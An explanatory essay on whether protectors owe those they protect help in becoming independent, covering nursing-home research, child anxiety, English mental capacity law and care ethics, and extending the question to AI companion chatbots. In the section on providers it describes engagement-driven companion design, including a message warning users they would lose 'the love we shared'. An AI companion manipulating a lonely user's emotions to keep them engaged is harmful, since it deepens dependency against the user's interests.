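# Protective duties, dependence and the obligation to foster independence

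## What dependence and vulnerability mean here

Parents, nurses, teachers and governments have duties to protect people at risk of harm. But protection can have the side effect of making people less able to manage without it. Some moral philosophers hold that a protector also owes the person help in becoming more independent. Others doubt that independence is the right aim, or that the protector should set the aim. Much of the debate comes from disability rights and from the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that starts from relations between people who need care and people who give it. The debate now also concerns companies that offer AI assistants and companions.

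### Two cases

A woman in her eighties lives in a care home. Arthritis has slowed her hands, but she can still dress herself if she has forty minutes. The morning shift has to get a dozen residents to breakfast, so a care worker dresses her in ten minutes. The care worker is gentle, but nobody has asked the woman whether she would prefer to dress herself.

A man in his fifties lives alone and has few friends. Every night he talks for an hour or more with a companion chatbot, an AI service that simulates a lasting personal relationship with its user. The chatbot asks about his day and brings up things he told it the night before. He looks forward to the conversations and sleeps better after them.

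Both people are fictional, but they have real counterparts. Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, followed 17 residents of two Dutch care units for about three hours each. One woman who could not express herself in speech put on her own jewellery, lipstick and blusher with one hand, then picked one of her three perfumes. Another said she felt unwell and did not want a shower. The nurse answered that it was Friday and put a slipper on the woman's foot even though she had kicked it away. The study is too small to show how common either scene is, but what the researchers saw led them to warn staff against taking over things that residents want to do themselves.

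The man's counterpart is Mike, in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Mike had created a companion called Anne on the app Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he said, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says other Soulmate users reported anxiety and sleep problems as well as grief. It also cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults reported using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

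### Vulnerability and the duty to protect

Vulnerability means being at raised risk of harm, or being less able than others to protect oneself from it. The woman could fall while she struggles with a stocking. The man could be harmed by loneliness, and perhaps by someone who offers to relieve it. This definition is close to the usual one in bioethics, as Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) report in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*. Some philosophers use the word more widely, to mean that every human being has a body and can suffer. Because this wider sense applies to everyone, it cannot identify the people to whom others owe something extra. Identifying them requires the comparison with others that "raised risk" implies.

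A protective duty is an obligation to shield someone from harm because they are exposed to it and one can prevent it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the classic account in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that the more one person's choices can affect another's interests, the greater the first person's responsibility to protect those interests. This responsibility doesn't require a promise or contract, and it doesn't depend on how the exposure came about. Rogers and colleagues side with the philosopher Eva Kittay against Goodin on this last point. They hold that the history of a relationship affects who should answer for someone's vulnerability and what the right response is. The disagreement matters little for the care worker, who did not cause the arthritis, but it could matter a good deal for a chatbot company that helped to produce the exposure.

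Philosophers also disagree about whether vulnerability itself creates duties or only signals that some other claim, such as need or the threat of harm, is present. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), introducing the essay collection *Vulnerability*, find the second view more plausible, though they do not argue for it there. On either view, the woman's stiff hands give the care worker a reason to do something, but do not yet settle whether she should do up the buttons or wait.

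### Where vulnerability comes from

In their 2012 article Rogers and colleagues sorted vulnerability by its source, and writers on AI companions have since borrowed the scheme.

*Inherent* vulnerability comes with being human, because humans have bodies, need other people and have feelings that others can hurt. Everyone can go hungry, but how vulnerable a person is to such harms varies with age, health and the support around them. The resident's frailty is therefore an inherent vulnerability, as is the man's need for company.

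*Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a family whose home has flooded. In a rich country, with insurance and government help, the family may spend some weeks in emergency accommodation and then recover. In a poor country without such help, the same flood can leave them vulnerable more or less permanently. Living alone is part of the man's situation, and a short-staffed morning shift is part of the woman's.

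Vulnerability from either source may be dispositional, meaning it could lead to harm in some conditions, or occurrent, meaning it calls for action now. Any resident of the home might fall one day, but a resident standing on one leg to put on a stocking needs support immediately.

*Pathogenic* vulnerability is the category that matters most for protective duties, and its definition has shifted. The 2012 article introduces it through responses to vulnerability that make things worse or create new vulnerabilities, then adds abuse, prejudice and oppression as causes. In the later introduction, Mackenzie and colleagues make it a subset of situational vulnerability and put abusive relationships and injustice first, with help that backfires as a further cause. Both versions distinguish pathogenic vulnerability by how it undermines people's control over their lives or deepens their sense of powerlessness.

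So the word covers harm from cruelty or indifference as well as harm by people who meant well. People with cognitive disabilities, for example, are open to sexual abuse by carers because they need care. Rogers gives an example of well-meant harm in a later chapter on research ethics, also titled *Vulnerability*. Guidelines for clinical research labelled pregnant women vulnerable, and researchers protected them by leaving them out of studies. Doctors therefore lack good evidence about which treatments are safe in pregnancy, and women who fall ill while pregnant bear the risk.

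Rogers and colleagues' main example is the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. The government meant to protect children from sexual abuse, and among other measures it restricted how families could spend their welfare income. Some communities welcomed parts of the programme. But the government had largely excluded the communities from the decisions, and it left their members more exposed than other Australians to legal sanctions and official intrusion at home.

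Writers on AI use different halves of the definition. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, keep only the part about help that backfires. Their examples are a system built to comfort people that deepens their dependency, and one built to reduce loneliness that displaces the relationships that would have relieved it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) calls the companion case pathogenic because the company's design choices helped make the user vulnerable. On Xu and colleagues' reading, a critic of the lonely man's chatbot must show that a remedy for his loneliness left him worse off. On the other reading, the critic need only show that the company made him vulnerable in a way he was not before.

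The wider definition of pathogenic vulnerability is more useful. It covers vulnerability that a bad relationship or institution produces or worsens, including through a response meant to reduce vulnerability. The word "bad" is essential, because every close friendship gives someone new power to hurt us, and nobody considers friendship pathogenic for that reason. Anyone who applies the term to a chatbot therefore needs to explain what is wrong with the relationship beyond the user's attachment.

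### Reliance, dependence and capacity

Reliance is using someone's or something's help for a task, whether or not one could do without it. Dependence is reliance that one cannot end without serious loss. The woman relies on the care worker to dress her but does not yet depend on her for it, because she could go back to dressing herself, which would take half an hour. She will depend on the care worker if a year of help leaves her unable to manage a sleeve. Whether the man depends on the service is a matter of how he would respond if it closed, not how often he logs in. He only relies on it if he would miss it for a week and then find something else to do with his evenings, but he depends on it if he would grieve as Mike did.

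Researchers who study conversations have to infer dependence from what people write. The rating guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, call for explicit evidence, such as a user's report of trying and failing to do something without the AI. They also caution that some remarks may reflect ordinary help-seeking, or just that the user finds the AI useful.

Nguyen and colleagues call turning to an AI for emotional support "emotional reliance" and say it is not a problem in itself. In their account, it becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Dependence, as defined above, concerns what a person would lose by stopping, and the term implies no criticism. A diabetic, for example, depends on insulin without being overreliant on it.

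Dependence and vulnerability are also distinct, though they often go together. The philosopher Susan Dodds links them closely. According to Joan Tronto's review of *Vulnerability*, Dodds holds that dependency occurs when a problem of vulnerability requires care to solve. This account fits an infant or a person with advanced dementia, but it fits less well for people who managed perfectly well before the help began, and these people are central to the dispute about AI.

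Dependence comes in three kinds, according to what the person would lose.

- **Skill dependence:** the person has lost the ability to do the task, or never built it, and practice might supply it. A student who cannot draft a paragraph without an AI assistant is in this position.
- **Practical dependence:** the person has arranged life around the help, or has an impairment that makes it necessary, and without it things would go undone. A wheelchair user who needs someone to lift her out of bed lacks no skill that practice could restore.
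- **Emotional dependence:** the person needs the helper for comfort or company, or to steady their feelings, and would suffer without it.

These don't always occur together. Mike may have been able to manage every part of his day without Anne and still have been heartbroken. The LLM-D12, a psychological scale that Nguyen and colleagues mention, reflects part of this difference by measuring instrumental dependency on AI for tasks separately from relational dependency.

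Capacity is what a person is able to do, decide or bear, with or without help. The definition includes help because people can do much of what they do only when someone has set things up properly. One resident in the Dutch study had little strength in her hands but ate on her own when the kitchen had cooked the food until it was soft. The definition includes what a person can bear because, for the lonely man, the relevant capacity may be getting through an evening alone.

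### Two senses of independence

People who say that help should make someone more independent may mean self-sufficiency, which is managing without help. They may also mean self-direction, which is deciding how one lives and which help one uses, even when one needs a lot of help.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities firmly favors self-direction in its *General comment No. 5* (2017). It defines independent living as the freedom to choose and control, not solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. Under its model of personal assistance, the disabled person controls the money, recruits and trains her assistants, and decides when and how they help. Someone who lives this way with round-the-clock assistance has very little self-sufficiency but a lot of self-direction. Conversely, a resident who washes and dresses without help could still live under all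 the conditions the Committee identifies as marks of an institution, including rigid routines and little say over who assists.

Research on nursing homes similarly distinguishes decisional autonomy, the ability to make a choice, from executional autonomy, the ability to carry it out. Van Loon and colleagues found that some residents even let others make some of their decisions. One woman's daughter came every day and chose her mother's clothes. The researchers count this as a way of keeping autonomy because residents trusted relatives to know their preferences.

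Suppose the woman in the dressing case would rather save her strength for the garden and asks the care worker to dress her. She gives up some self-sufficiency but keeps her self-direction. In the actual case nobody asked her, so she has lost some of both. A manager who cared only about self-sufficiency might order staff to leave her to dress herself, but if she did not want that, the order would override her just as the rushed dressing does. Fostering her independence can therefore mean either dressing her when she asks or leaving her to do it herself, and much of the dispute arises because people have different senses of independence in mind.

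### Providers and the question

The man chooses to open the app, so he appears to direct his own life, but the provider, the company that offers the AI service, is also involved. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* points out that users confide in the companion while the provider, from outside the conversation, controls what happens to what they disclose. After a 2023 update, users found that a different policy governed intimate things they had already disclosed, and they had no way to challenge the change.

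Engagement-driven design means building and tuning a product so that people use it more often, for longer at a time, or for more months. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* gives the example of a message warning users that they will lose "the love we shared" and their memories together. Lasting memory and constant availability are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues list them alongside engagement incentives as things that can make a user's situation risky, but both can also serve the user well. Whether a feature is engagement-driven depends on what the company was trying to increase.

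The question is whether someone with a protective duty must also help the other person depend on them less, and whether any such obligation extends to AI providers. One view, from the ethics of care, is that good care builds the other person's capacity, often by fading, which means withdrawing help gradually as the person becomes able to do more. A second view, rooted in disability rights, is that people need help they can count on and control, and that dependence is not a defect. A third, more liberal view leaves reliance to the user's choice, at least where it has the user's reflective endorsement, meaning that the user would approve of it after thinking it over with the relevant facts. A fourth view is that AI providers have a duty to help users rely less on their products.

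## How protective help can make people less able to cope

Accepting help can leave someone less capable in at least five ways. They may stop practising a task because the helper does it for them. They may take the help as a sign that they can't manage, and lose confidence. If they get attention mainly when they struggle, they may struggle more. Friends and relatives may lose touch because one helper now meets every need. And once an official calls someone vulnerable, other people may feel free to overrule their decisions. Most of the experiments on these mechanisms took place in nursing homes between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the most famous one provides weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

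### When the helper takes over

A care worker who dresses a resident in ten minutes saves half an hour, but the resident misses a morning's practice at movements that arthritis is already making harder. After some weeks she is slower, so dressing her seems even more sensible, and the worker starts doing the parts she had still managed alone. A skill that fades without use and a shift with too little time are enough to cause this, even if nobody thinks badly of her.

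Short staffing is the obvious reason to take over, but *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports others, based on interviews with 12 nursing assistants at five homes in Hunan, China. The assistants expected to be blamed if a resident got hurt while doing something alone, whereas a resident's slow loss of a skill has no immediate consequences for whoever is on duty. Families wanted staff to do more so that their relative could do less. One assistant recalled an examination that covered falls, pressure injuries and moving people by wheelchair or stretcher. Interviews with twelve volunteers can't show how common these pressures are, but they help explain why staff who know that moving about is good for residents still do everything for them.

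*A multi-center trial-based economic evaluation of the SELF-program* argues that nurses who take over tasks unnecessarily, even out of kindness, may add to their own workload rather than save time. If a resident loses the ability to dress herself because nurses always do it for her, she will need their help every morning.

The SELF-program is a Dutch attempt to break this loop by training nursing home staff to encourage residents to do more for themselves. *Effectiveness of the "SELF-program" in Dutch Nursing Home Care* (Vluggen, Metzelthin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 28 wards, with 287 nurses and 241 residents, to usual care or to seven training sessions over three months. Nurses on the trained wards did encourage residents more. Their residents seemed to lose self-reliance a little more slowly, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about nine times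 in a hundred, and the researchers counted the result as no effect. Perhaps the nurses changed too little, or nine months was too short to see a difference in frail people. The trial was much larger than the classic experiments, but it did not show that encouragement preserves ability. Trials of similar programmes for people who live at home are also inconclusive. Bennett, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of Reablement or restorative homecare interventions and outcome effects*, found only eight and judged that five of them had weaknesses that might have biased the results.

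People need practice at tolerating distress as well as at doing tasks, and here the better evidence comes from families. Suppose a child is terrified of sleeping alone and a parent lets her into the parents' bed. Her fear stops at once, which relieves them both, so they do the same the next night. But she never stays afraid long enough to learn that the fear would have passed. Psychologists call this family accommodation, a term that also covers repeatedly answering the same worried question or speaking for a child who is afraid to speak.

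In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020), Eli Lebowitz and colleagues tested what happens when parents stop accommodating a child's anxiety. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to 12 weekly sessions of either cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard talking treatment, or a treatment in which therapists met only the parents. The therapists taught these parents to reduce their accommodation step by step, while telling the child that they understood the fear and were confident the child could cope with it. The children in the parent-only group did about as well as those who had therapy themselves, and their parents reduced their accommodation more.

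So changing how helpers behave can relieve the helped person's problem, even if no therapist ever meets that person. However, the trial had no untreated group, and some anxious children improve with time. The parents withdrew help and also expressed confidence in their children, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two or show that withdrawing help alone would work.

### Help as a verdict on the person

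Lack of practice weakens a person's ability to cope over weeks or months, but help can weaken it much faster if the person takes it as a judgement of what they can do. If a helper steps in unasked, the person may conclude that the helper doubts their ability. They then expect to fail and give up sooner on the next attempt, which makes the helper's doubt seem justified.

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested this with jigsaw puzzles in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups. One group got hands-on help with a simple puzzle, another got encouragement but had to place the pieces themselves, and the third got neither. When the researchers tested everyone again, the encouraged residents had improved and the helped residents had got worse. Disuse is an unlikely explanation, since a few short sessions of help don't give anyone time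 to lose a skill. Discouragement is a better one. But the residents were tested on a puzzle soon after the sessions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or extends to more important tasks, such as getting dressed.

Langer had already run a more famous experiment with Judith Rodin at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, described in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). Residents of one floor heard a talk that stressed their responsibility for themselves, and they got some choices to make and a plant to look after. On another floor the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff looked after the plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others, and felt better. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, which gives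 a sample of 45, average happiness three weeks after the talks had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other.

Langer and Rodin's design is weak because they randomised two floors rather than individual residents. A popular nurse on one floor or a bad week on the other would look like an effect of the talk. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, call the study a classic but acknowledge criticism over which part of the intervention made the difference. The study would support the idea that protective help discourages people only if hearing that the staff would see to everything did harm. Because every resident heard one talk or the other, the results can't distinguish any such harm from the good that responsibility did.

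A follow-up made the study famous. Eighteen months after the talks, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. Rodin and Langer reported this in 1977 as a statistically significant difference. The journal then published a correction, which far fewer people seem to have read. Christopher Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, looked it up for a mailing list of psychology teachers. The correction lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about eight times in a hundred. Green doubted that the journal would have published such a result. He also ran a more common test on the death counts, and that result was not significant either.

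Even the corrected figure overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if 91 people on two floors had each received the treatment separately. More responsibility may well have done these residents good. But there is very little evidence that looking after a plant halves an old person's risk of death, a claim psychology teachers repeated for decades.

### Attention for helplessness

When a resident struggles with a sleeve, staff soon come over, talk to her and touch her arm, but they leave her to it if she manages on her own. If she has little company, she may start to struggle more often without meaning to.

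The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues went into nursing homes to see whether staff behave this way. In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980), observers watched 17 staff and 36 residents over 23 days and recorded 1,428 acts in sequence. They classed each resident's acts of self-care as independent or dependent, and the staff's acts by which of the two they supported. Staff most often responded to dependent acts by supporting the dependence, and even when a resident did something independent, they supported dependence more often than independence. For example, a staff member might take the flannel from a woman who has begun to wash her own face.

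Observers can do such coding consistently, even though it sounds subjective. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, a similar study of six staff and the 48 people they cared for, the observers' agreement ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

Baltes and colleagues then repeated the work with 40 residents, observing them for 14 days at a time on three occasions, three months apart. *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* reports that dependent self-care reliably brought support, while independent self-care brought no particular response. Staff in this study therefore ignored independence, whereas staff in the earlier study had tended to override it.

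Either pattern could teach people to be helpless, but it is less clear whether it did so in these homes. In the 1980 study, residents' most frequent acts were independent ones, despite how the staff responded. Barton and colleagues inferred that something other than the staff sustained this independence, perhaps the satisfaction of managing alone. In the replication, residents' behaviour stayed much the same across the three occasions, and it was similar whether they had lived in the home for a long or a short time. If attention steadily trained people into dependence, the long-stayers should have been more dependent. Residents may have become dependent in their first weeks, before they were observed. Or staff may often have been responding appropriately to people who needed help.

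*The distinctiveness of human aging II* nevertheless treats later work by Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl as strong evidence that staff can create needs in residents who didn't have them. Observation alone can't establish this, but a 1994 experiment by Baltes and colleagues comes closer. They trained caregivers to balance residents' need for help against their need for autonomy. According to Baltes and Carstensen, the caregivers shifted their support towards independent behaviour, and the residents then did more for themselves. This is the best evidence that the staff's responses were part of the cause of residents' dependence.

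It's also a more encouraging result than Vluggen and colleagues found in their much larger trial. The two may be compatible, since Baltes's team looked at how residents behaved, while Vluggen's team looked at how self-reliant they were. Baltes and Carstensen say that older people can return to looking after themselves when they get prompts, time and rewards. People who recover a skill that easily can't have lost it completely. Perhaps giving people attention for helplessness mostly stops them from using abilities they still have. If so, a change of routine could undo much of the harm, provided it came before disuse had weakened those abilities.

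Baltes did not conclude that dependent behaviour is always a bad sign. She and Laura Carstensen give the example of someone who asks for help walking to the music room. If she mainly wants to keep playing the piano, the request makes sense because it saves her strength for playing. If she wants to keep her legs strong, the same request works against her, though an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

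The example illustrates a more general account of ageing well that Baltes developed with her husband Paul. On this account, older people choose the few goals that matter most to them, work at getting better at those, and find substitutes for what they can no longer do, such as handing a task to somebody else. Baltes and Carstensen add that dependence can secure company, while striving for autonomy may leave a person isolated. The resident who fumbles with her sleeve may have found the only reliable way of getting someone to sit with her for ten minutes. If so, her helplessness is a fairly shrewd response to a lonely place, and a programme that trained the staff to praise her buttoning but gave her no other company could leave her worse off.

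This qualification weakens any argument that infers harm simply from the number of dependent acts. It doesn't excuse the rushed care worker, who never found out what the resident wanted to save her strength for. And even if accepting help is a sensible trade-off, the pianist's legs will still weaken. Baltes and Carstensen also thought that old people often have too little asked of them, and that overprotective surroundings hold many of them back.

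### When other support falls away

A person can keep every skill and plenty of confidence and still become more dependent because other sources of help have gone. For example, a neighbour who used to look in on an old man every evening stops once a paid carer comes daily. He stops ringing her because he no longer needs to. After a year, both would find it awkward to start again. He notices the loss only when the carer leaves, so a study that measures his wellbeing while the help continues will miss it.

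Having fewer contacts is not necessarily a loss. Baltes and Carstensen cite evidence that people let their more distant acquaintances go as they grow old but keep the relationships they care about, and that they can be more satisfied as a result. The danger is having only one source of support, particularly one that may end.

Richard Schulz's research shows that ending a form of support can affect the people who received it. In a 1976 experiment, he had students visit residents of a retirement home. The 40 participants were in four groups. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, one had no choice but knew about the visits in advance, one was visited at random times, and one had no visits. The residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the rest in both health and mood. The visits stopped when the study ended.

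In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978), Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents after 24, 30 and 42 months. The groups that had benefited from the visits had declined steeply, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group had started with only about ten people, so one or two illnesses could explain much of this. The study also didn't show that the visits had displaced anyone else. The residents may have got used to controlling a pleasant part of their week and taken its loss hard. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the assumption that temporary kindness can do no harm. The benefit in Langer and Rodin's study, if it was real, seemed to last longer, perhaps because those residents kept their plants when the researchers left, whereas Schulz's residents had controlled visits that depended on the students.

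### The label "vulnerable"

Once an official has classed somebody as vulnerable, other people may start to treat that person's decisions as symptoms. They may take a refusal of help as a sign of confusion or of a relative's influence, so someone else makes the decision and the person has even less power to look after their own interests. Paperwork alone can cause a mild form of this problem. The Hunan nursing assistants decided how much to help by the care level on a resident's assessment form, but the level didn't show which tasks the resident could still do.

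English law provides a much stronger example. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Such an adult can ordinarily refuse medical treatment, even if her doctors disagree. But the High Court also has an inherent jurisdiction, a power that doesn't come from any statute, and it has used this to protect adults who have capacity but may be under pressure from others. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 that the power had survived the Act. The power is broad. One judge's list of things that might prevent genuine consent included tiredness, shock and pain as well as deception.

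The philosopher Jonathan Lewis (2021), in *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy?*, argues that the court responds to such adults in two ways. One is to try to remove the pressure so that the person can decide freely. In a 2010 case, a judge found that Mrs A's decision to stop taking contraception was the product of her husband's influence, and that she lacked capacity to decide as things stood. He wanted her to have help and discussion, away from her husband's pressure, so that she could reach her own decision. Lewis objects that even this approach secures only the conditions for valid consent, and that the court never asks whether the person can reason soundly from her own values. That may be so, but the judge at least meant Mrs A to make the decision herself.

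At other times the court lets somebody else decide in the person's best interests. Lewis's main example is Mr Mazhar, a 26-year-old with muscular dystrophy who used a ventilator to breathe. He lived with his mother and sisters, who had trained to give him specialist care, and National Health Service (NHS) staff looked after him at home. Nobody disputed that he had the capacity to decide about his care. One weekend the NHS trust had no staff to send, so it applied to a High Court judge outside normal hours, without telling Mr Mazhar, for an order to take him to hospital. The trust said that his mother lacked the training to look after him and that his relatives' forceful views were oppressing him. Mr Mazhar had said plainly that he didn't want to go. The judge made the order, which also allowed the hospital to keep him there, before Mr Mazhar had any chance to speak to the court.

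Lewis's earlier paper, *Capturing and Promoting the Autonomy of Capacitous Vulnerable Adults*, notes that another judge later accepted that the trust had been wrong about both the mother's training and the relatives' influence. In October 2020 the case reached the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Baker found that the original order had been a mistake. The trust had not explained why it needed to go ahead without telling Mr Mazhar. The order did not show that the judge had asked whether there was reason to believe there had been undue influence, and the evidence for it was in any case plainly insufficient.

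Baker called the procedural failure a "gross and obvious irregularity", but Lewis points to a wider problem. Lewis rightly says that the judge could not lawfully have made such an order about an adult with capacity unless the law regarded him as vulnerable. The claim that Mr Mazhar's family was oppressing him allowed the court to set aside his refusal. Still, it's hard to believe that the judge would have made the order after speaking to Mr Mazhar by phone. A rule that the court must hear from the person first would prevent many such mistakes while leaving it able to help people whose relatives really are coercing them. Baker also acknowledged the temptation of a "protection imperative" in courts whose job is to protect, but he didn't decide whether the jurisdiction can ever justify detaining an adult who has capacity.

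Unhurried decisions can carry the same danger. In two judgments about a man known as TZ, the court held that he had the capacity to consent to sex, but treated whether he could decide whom to have contact with as a separate matter. Lewis cites the legal scholar Beverley Clough, who points out that this allowed the court to make best-interests decisions about particular relationships. TZ could receive "support" he had not asked for and did not want.

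Protective measures can make people less able to cope, as well as wrong them. Lewis argues that a refusal works only if other people treat it as one. However tough-minded Mr Mazhar was, he lost the power to refuse as soon as the judge signed the order, which was supposed to protect his freedom to decide. On Lewis's account, this is pathogenic vulnerability, the kind that a bad response creates or makes worse. The order also took him away from the relatives who knew best how to care for him.

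Lewis also claims, in an earlier paper, that people who lose their say in this way may come to trust themselves less and so become easier to coerce. This would be the same effect as with the jigsaw puzzle, but with far higher stakes. Lewis accepts that it depends on the individual, and court judgments, the main evidence here, don't record how people fared afterwards.

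## The view that good care builds the other person's capacity

If well-meant help can leave people less able to cope, a helper may owe them more than protection. Several writers have argued that good care builds the other person's capacity, and that a helper who neglects this fails at care, however kind or hard-working they are. Some start from what it is to care for someone, and others from what we owe to people who need us. They disagree on many points, including whether a helper should try to become unnecessary.

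### Giving that aims to end itself

The best-known statement of the view comes from outside care ethics, in *The Four Loves* (1960) by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis. Lewis writes that the love that gives "must work towards its own abdication," meaning that it should aim to bring people to the point where they no longer need the gift. In his examples, parents feed children so that the children will soon feed themselves, and teachers teach so that their pupils will soon be able to do without them.

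He thinks this is hard because affection includes a need to be needed. Affection aims at the other person's good, but "only the good it can itself give". Unless a less possessive love restrains it, it will lead the carer to keep the other person needy or invent needs for them.

C. S. Lewis gives the example of Mrs Fidget, who was known throughout the neighbourhood for living for her family. She did all the washing, badly, although the family could afford a laundry and begged her to use one. She cooked hot meals in midsummer for people who liked cold ones, and she sat up until two or three in the morning for anyone who was out late. She treated her daughter as delicate and let the doctor discuss the girl's health only with her. After Mrs Fidget died, the daughter took riding lessons, danced all night and played a lot of tennis. Lewis is sure that Mrs Fidget knew how miserable she made her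 family, but if she had stopped, she would have had to admit that they could manage without her.

C. S. Lewis's Mrs Fidget is a comic portrait, not evidence, and she has two different faults. She kept her daughter from finding out what she could do. Her husband and sons were presumably already capable of eating a cold lunch, and she wronged them by ignoring what they said they wanted. The family also wanted to send the washing out, which would have meant relying on a laundry. Lewis sees nothing wrong with that, because he wants the giver to welcome the other person's good from whatever source it comes. That giver should abdicate, but the recipient may still need plenty of help from other people.

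He saw the same danger in his own job as a university teacher. His example was Dr Quartz, a devoted tutor who worked hard to make his pupils independent but couldn't bear it when they were. Former pupils used to visit him in the evenings for long discussions. Sooner or later each disagreed with him, and from then on he was always busy when they called.

### Care as helping someone grow

In *On Caring* (1971), the American philosopher Milton Mayeroff defined caring for a person as helping them grow. In his view, people grow by choosing their own values, making more of their own decisions and finding things of their own to care about. The carer follows the direction of this growth rather than choosing it. The book came out more than a decade before care ethics became a recognised field, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists it among the original works.

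A caring parent still makes important decisions for a small child, sometimes just to keep her safe. But the parent makes them in a way that should strengthen the child's ability to decide, and explains the reasons if possible. Someone caring for an adult provides information, suggests alternatives and points out consequences, then leaves the decision to the adult. Mayeroff also thinks care takes patience, because an impatient person takes time away from others. For example, a care worker who can't wait forty minutes for a resident to dress herself takes away the time she needs to do it.

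Mayeroff says that an overprotective father isn't caring for his child at all, because he is "responding more to his own needs" than to the child's need to grow. Most people would say that the father cares too much, or cares badly. Mayeroff even says that if the other person basically doesn't grow, then whatever I am doing, I am not caring. This can't be right as it stands, because a good teacher whose pupil falls ill and learns nothing all year has not stopped caring for the pupil. It is more sensible to treat a lack of growth as a warning that should make the helper ask what is going wrong.

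Mayeroff is easier on helpers than C. S. Lewis in other ways. He regards feeling needed as an ordinary part of caring, so long as the carer experiences it as a trust and not as power over someone. He also thinks a helper can build someone's capacity without aiming to end the relationship. Psychotherapy should aim to end, because the patient comes to take responsibility for his own life. But parents who help a child become independent don't intend to end the relationship, and friends who help each other grow hope the friendship will continue indefinitely.

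### Keeping a child safe and letting her grow

Growth often involves danger, and the philosopher Sara Ruddick made this tension part of her account of parenting. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989) she argued that three aims define the work of raising a child. Keller (2010) sets them out in *Rethinking Ruddick and the Ethnocentrism Critique of Maternal Thinking*. Preservative love keeps the child alive. Fostering growth develops her emotionally, mentally, sexually and socially. The third aim is to train her to be someone other people accept and her mother can appreciate. Ruddick's "mother" is anyone who takes on this work seriously. In *Making Connections Between Parenting and Peace*, Ruddick writes of "parents" and includes teachers, neighbours and paid caregivers.

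These aims often conflict. If a child wants to walk to the shop alone, Ruddick asks, should her mother worry about her safety or applaud her growing ability to look after herself? The mother should probably do both, and Ruddick offers no rule that ranks one above the other. So protection isn't a lower form of care that parents should give up as soon as they can, and a parent who thought only about growth would also fail the child.

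Ruddick thought that raising children teaches parents the limits of protection. In a radio interview, Focus 580's *Maternal Thinking*, she spoke of the deep knowledge that one cannot control the world and that one's best efforts won't guarantee a child's safety. That is a reason to let a child walk to the shop, since keeping her at home would not make her completely safe either and would deprive her of practice at crossing roads.

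What counts as growth, or as acceptable behaviour, also varies from place to place. Ruddick compared mothering with other practices that have their own goals, such as horse racing. *Constructing Maternal Thinking*, a 1990 review of her book, replied that a jockey does much the same thing in England, Italy or the United States, whereas a mother's work depends on her place and culture. The philosopher María Lugones objected that Ruddick admitted to writing from a white, well-educated woman's experience but still produced a theory for all mothers. Keller thinks a modified version of the theory can survive this objection, but the objection is still a fair warning to any helper who feels sure what another person's growth would look like.

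Ruddick conceded more to Eva Kittay, who objected that Ruddick had written as if every child were "intact". Ruddick agreed and accepted Kittay's proposal to make fostering a child's capacity for joy a primary ideal of mothering. This was a substantial change, because a child who will never learn to dress herself may still have a great capacity for joy.

### Listening to the person who receives care

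A helper who wants someone to grow may misjudge what that person needs. C. S. Lewis mentions Jane Austen's Emma, who wants her friend Harriet to be happy, but only in the way Emma has planned. Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, two of the founders of care ethics, guard against this mistake by giving more authority to the person receiving care.

In *Caring* (1984), Noddings starts with attention, an idea she explains again in *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring*. The carer puts her own projects aside and quiets her own values until she has heard what the other person is going through. Her energy then flows towards that person's needs and projects, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. *Feminist Ethics*, from the textbook *Introduction to Ethics*, reprints a passage in which Noddings adds that the carer doesn't do this by putting herself in the other's shoes. That method can mislead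 her. A brisk young care worker might imagine being as slow as a resident, decide that she would hate it, and conclude that the resident would rather have help. If she asked, she might learn that the resident is proud of doing her own buttons.

Noddings's carer therefore has no fixed commitment to building capacity. If the resident wants to dress herself, the carer waits while she does it, but if the resident would rather save her strength for the garden, the carer dresses her. Similarly, a teacher may have to pause a lesson on fractions because a pupil needs comfort more.

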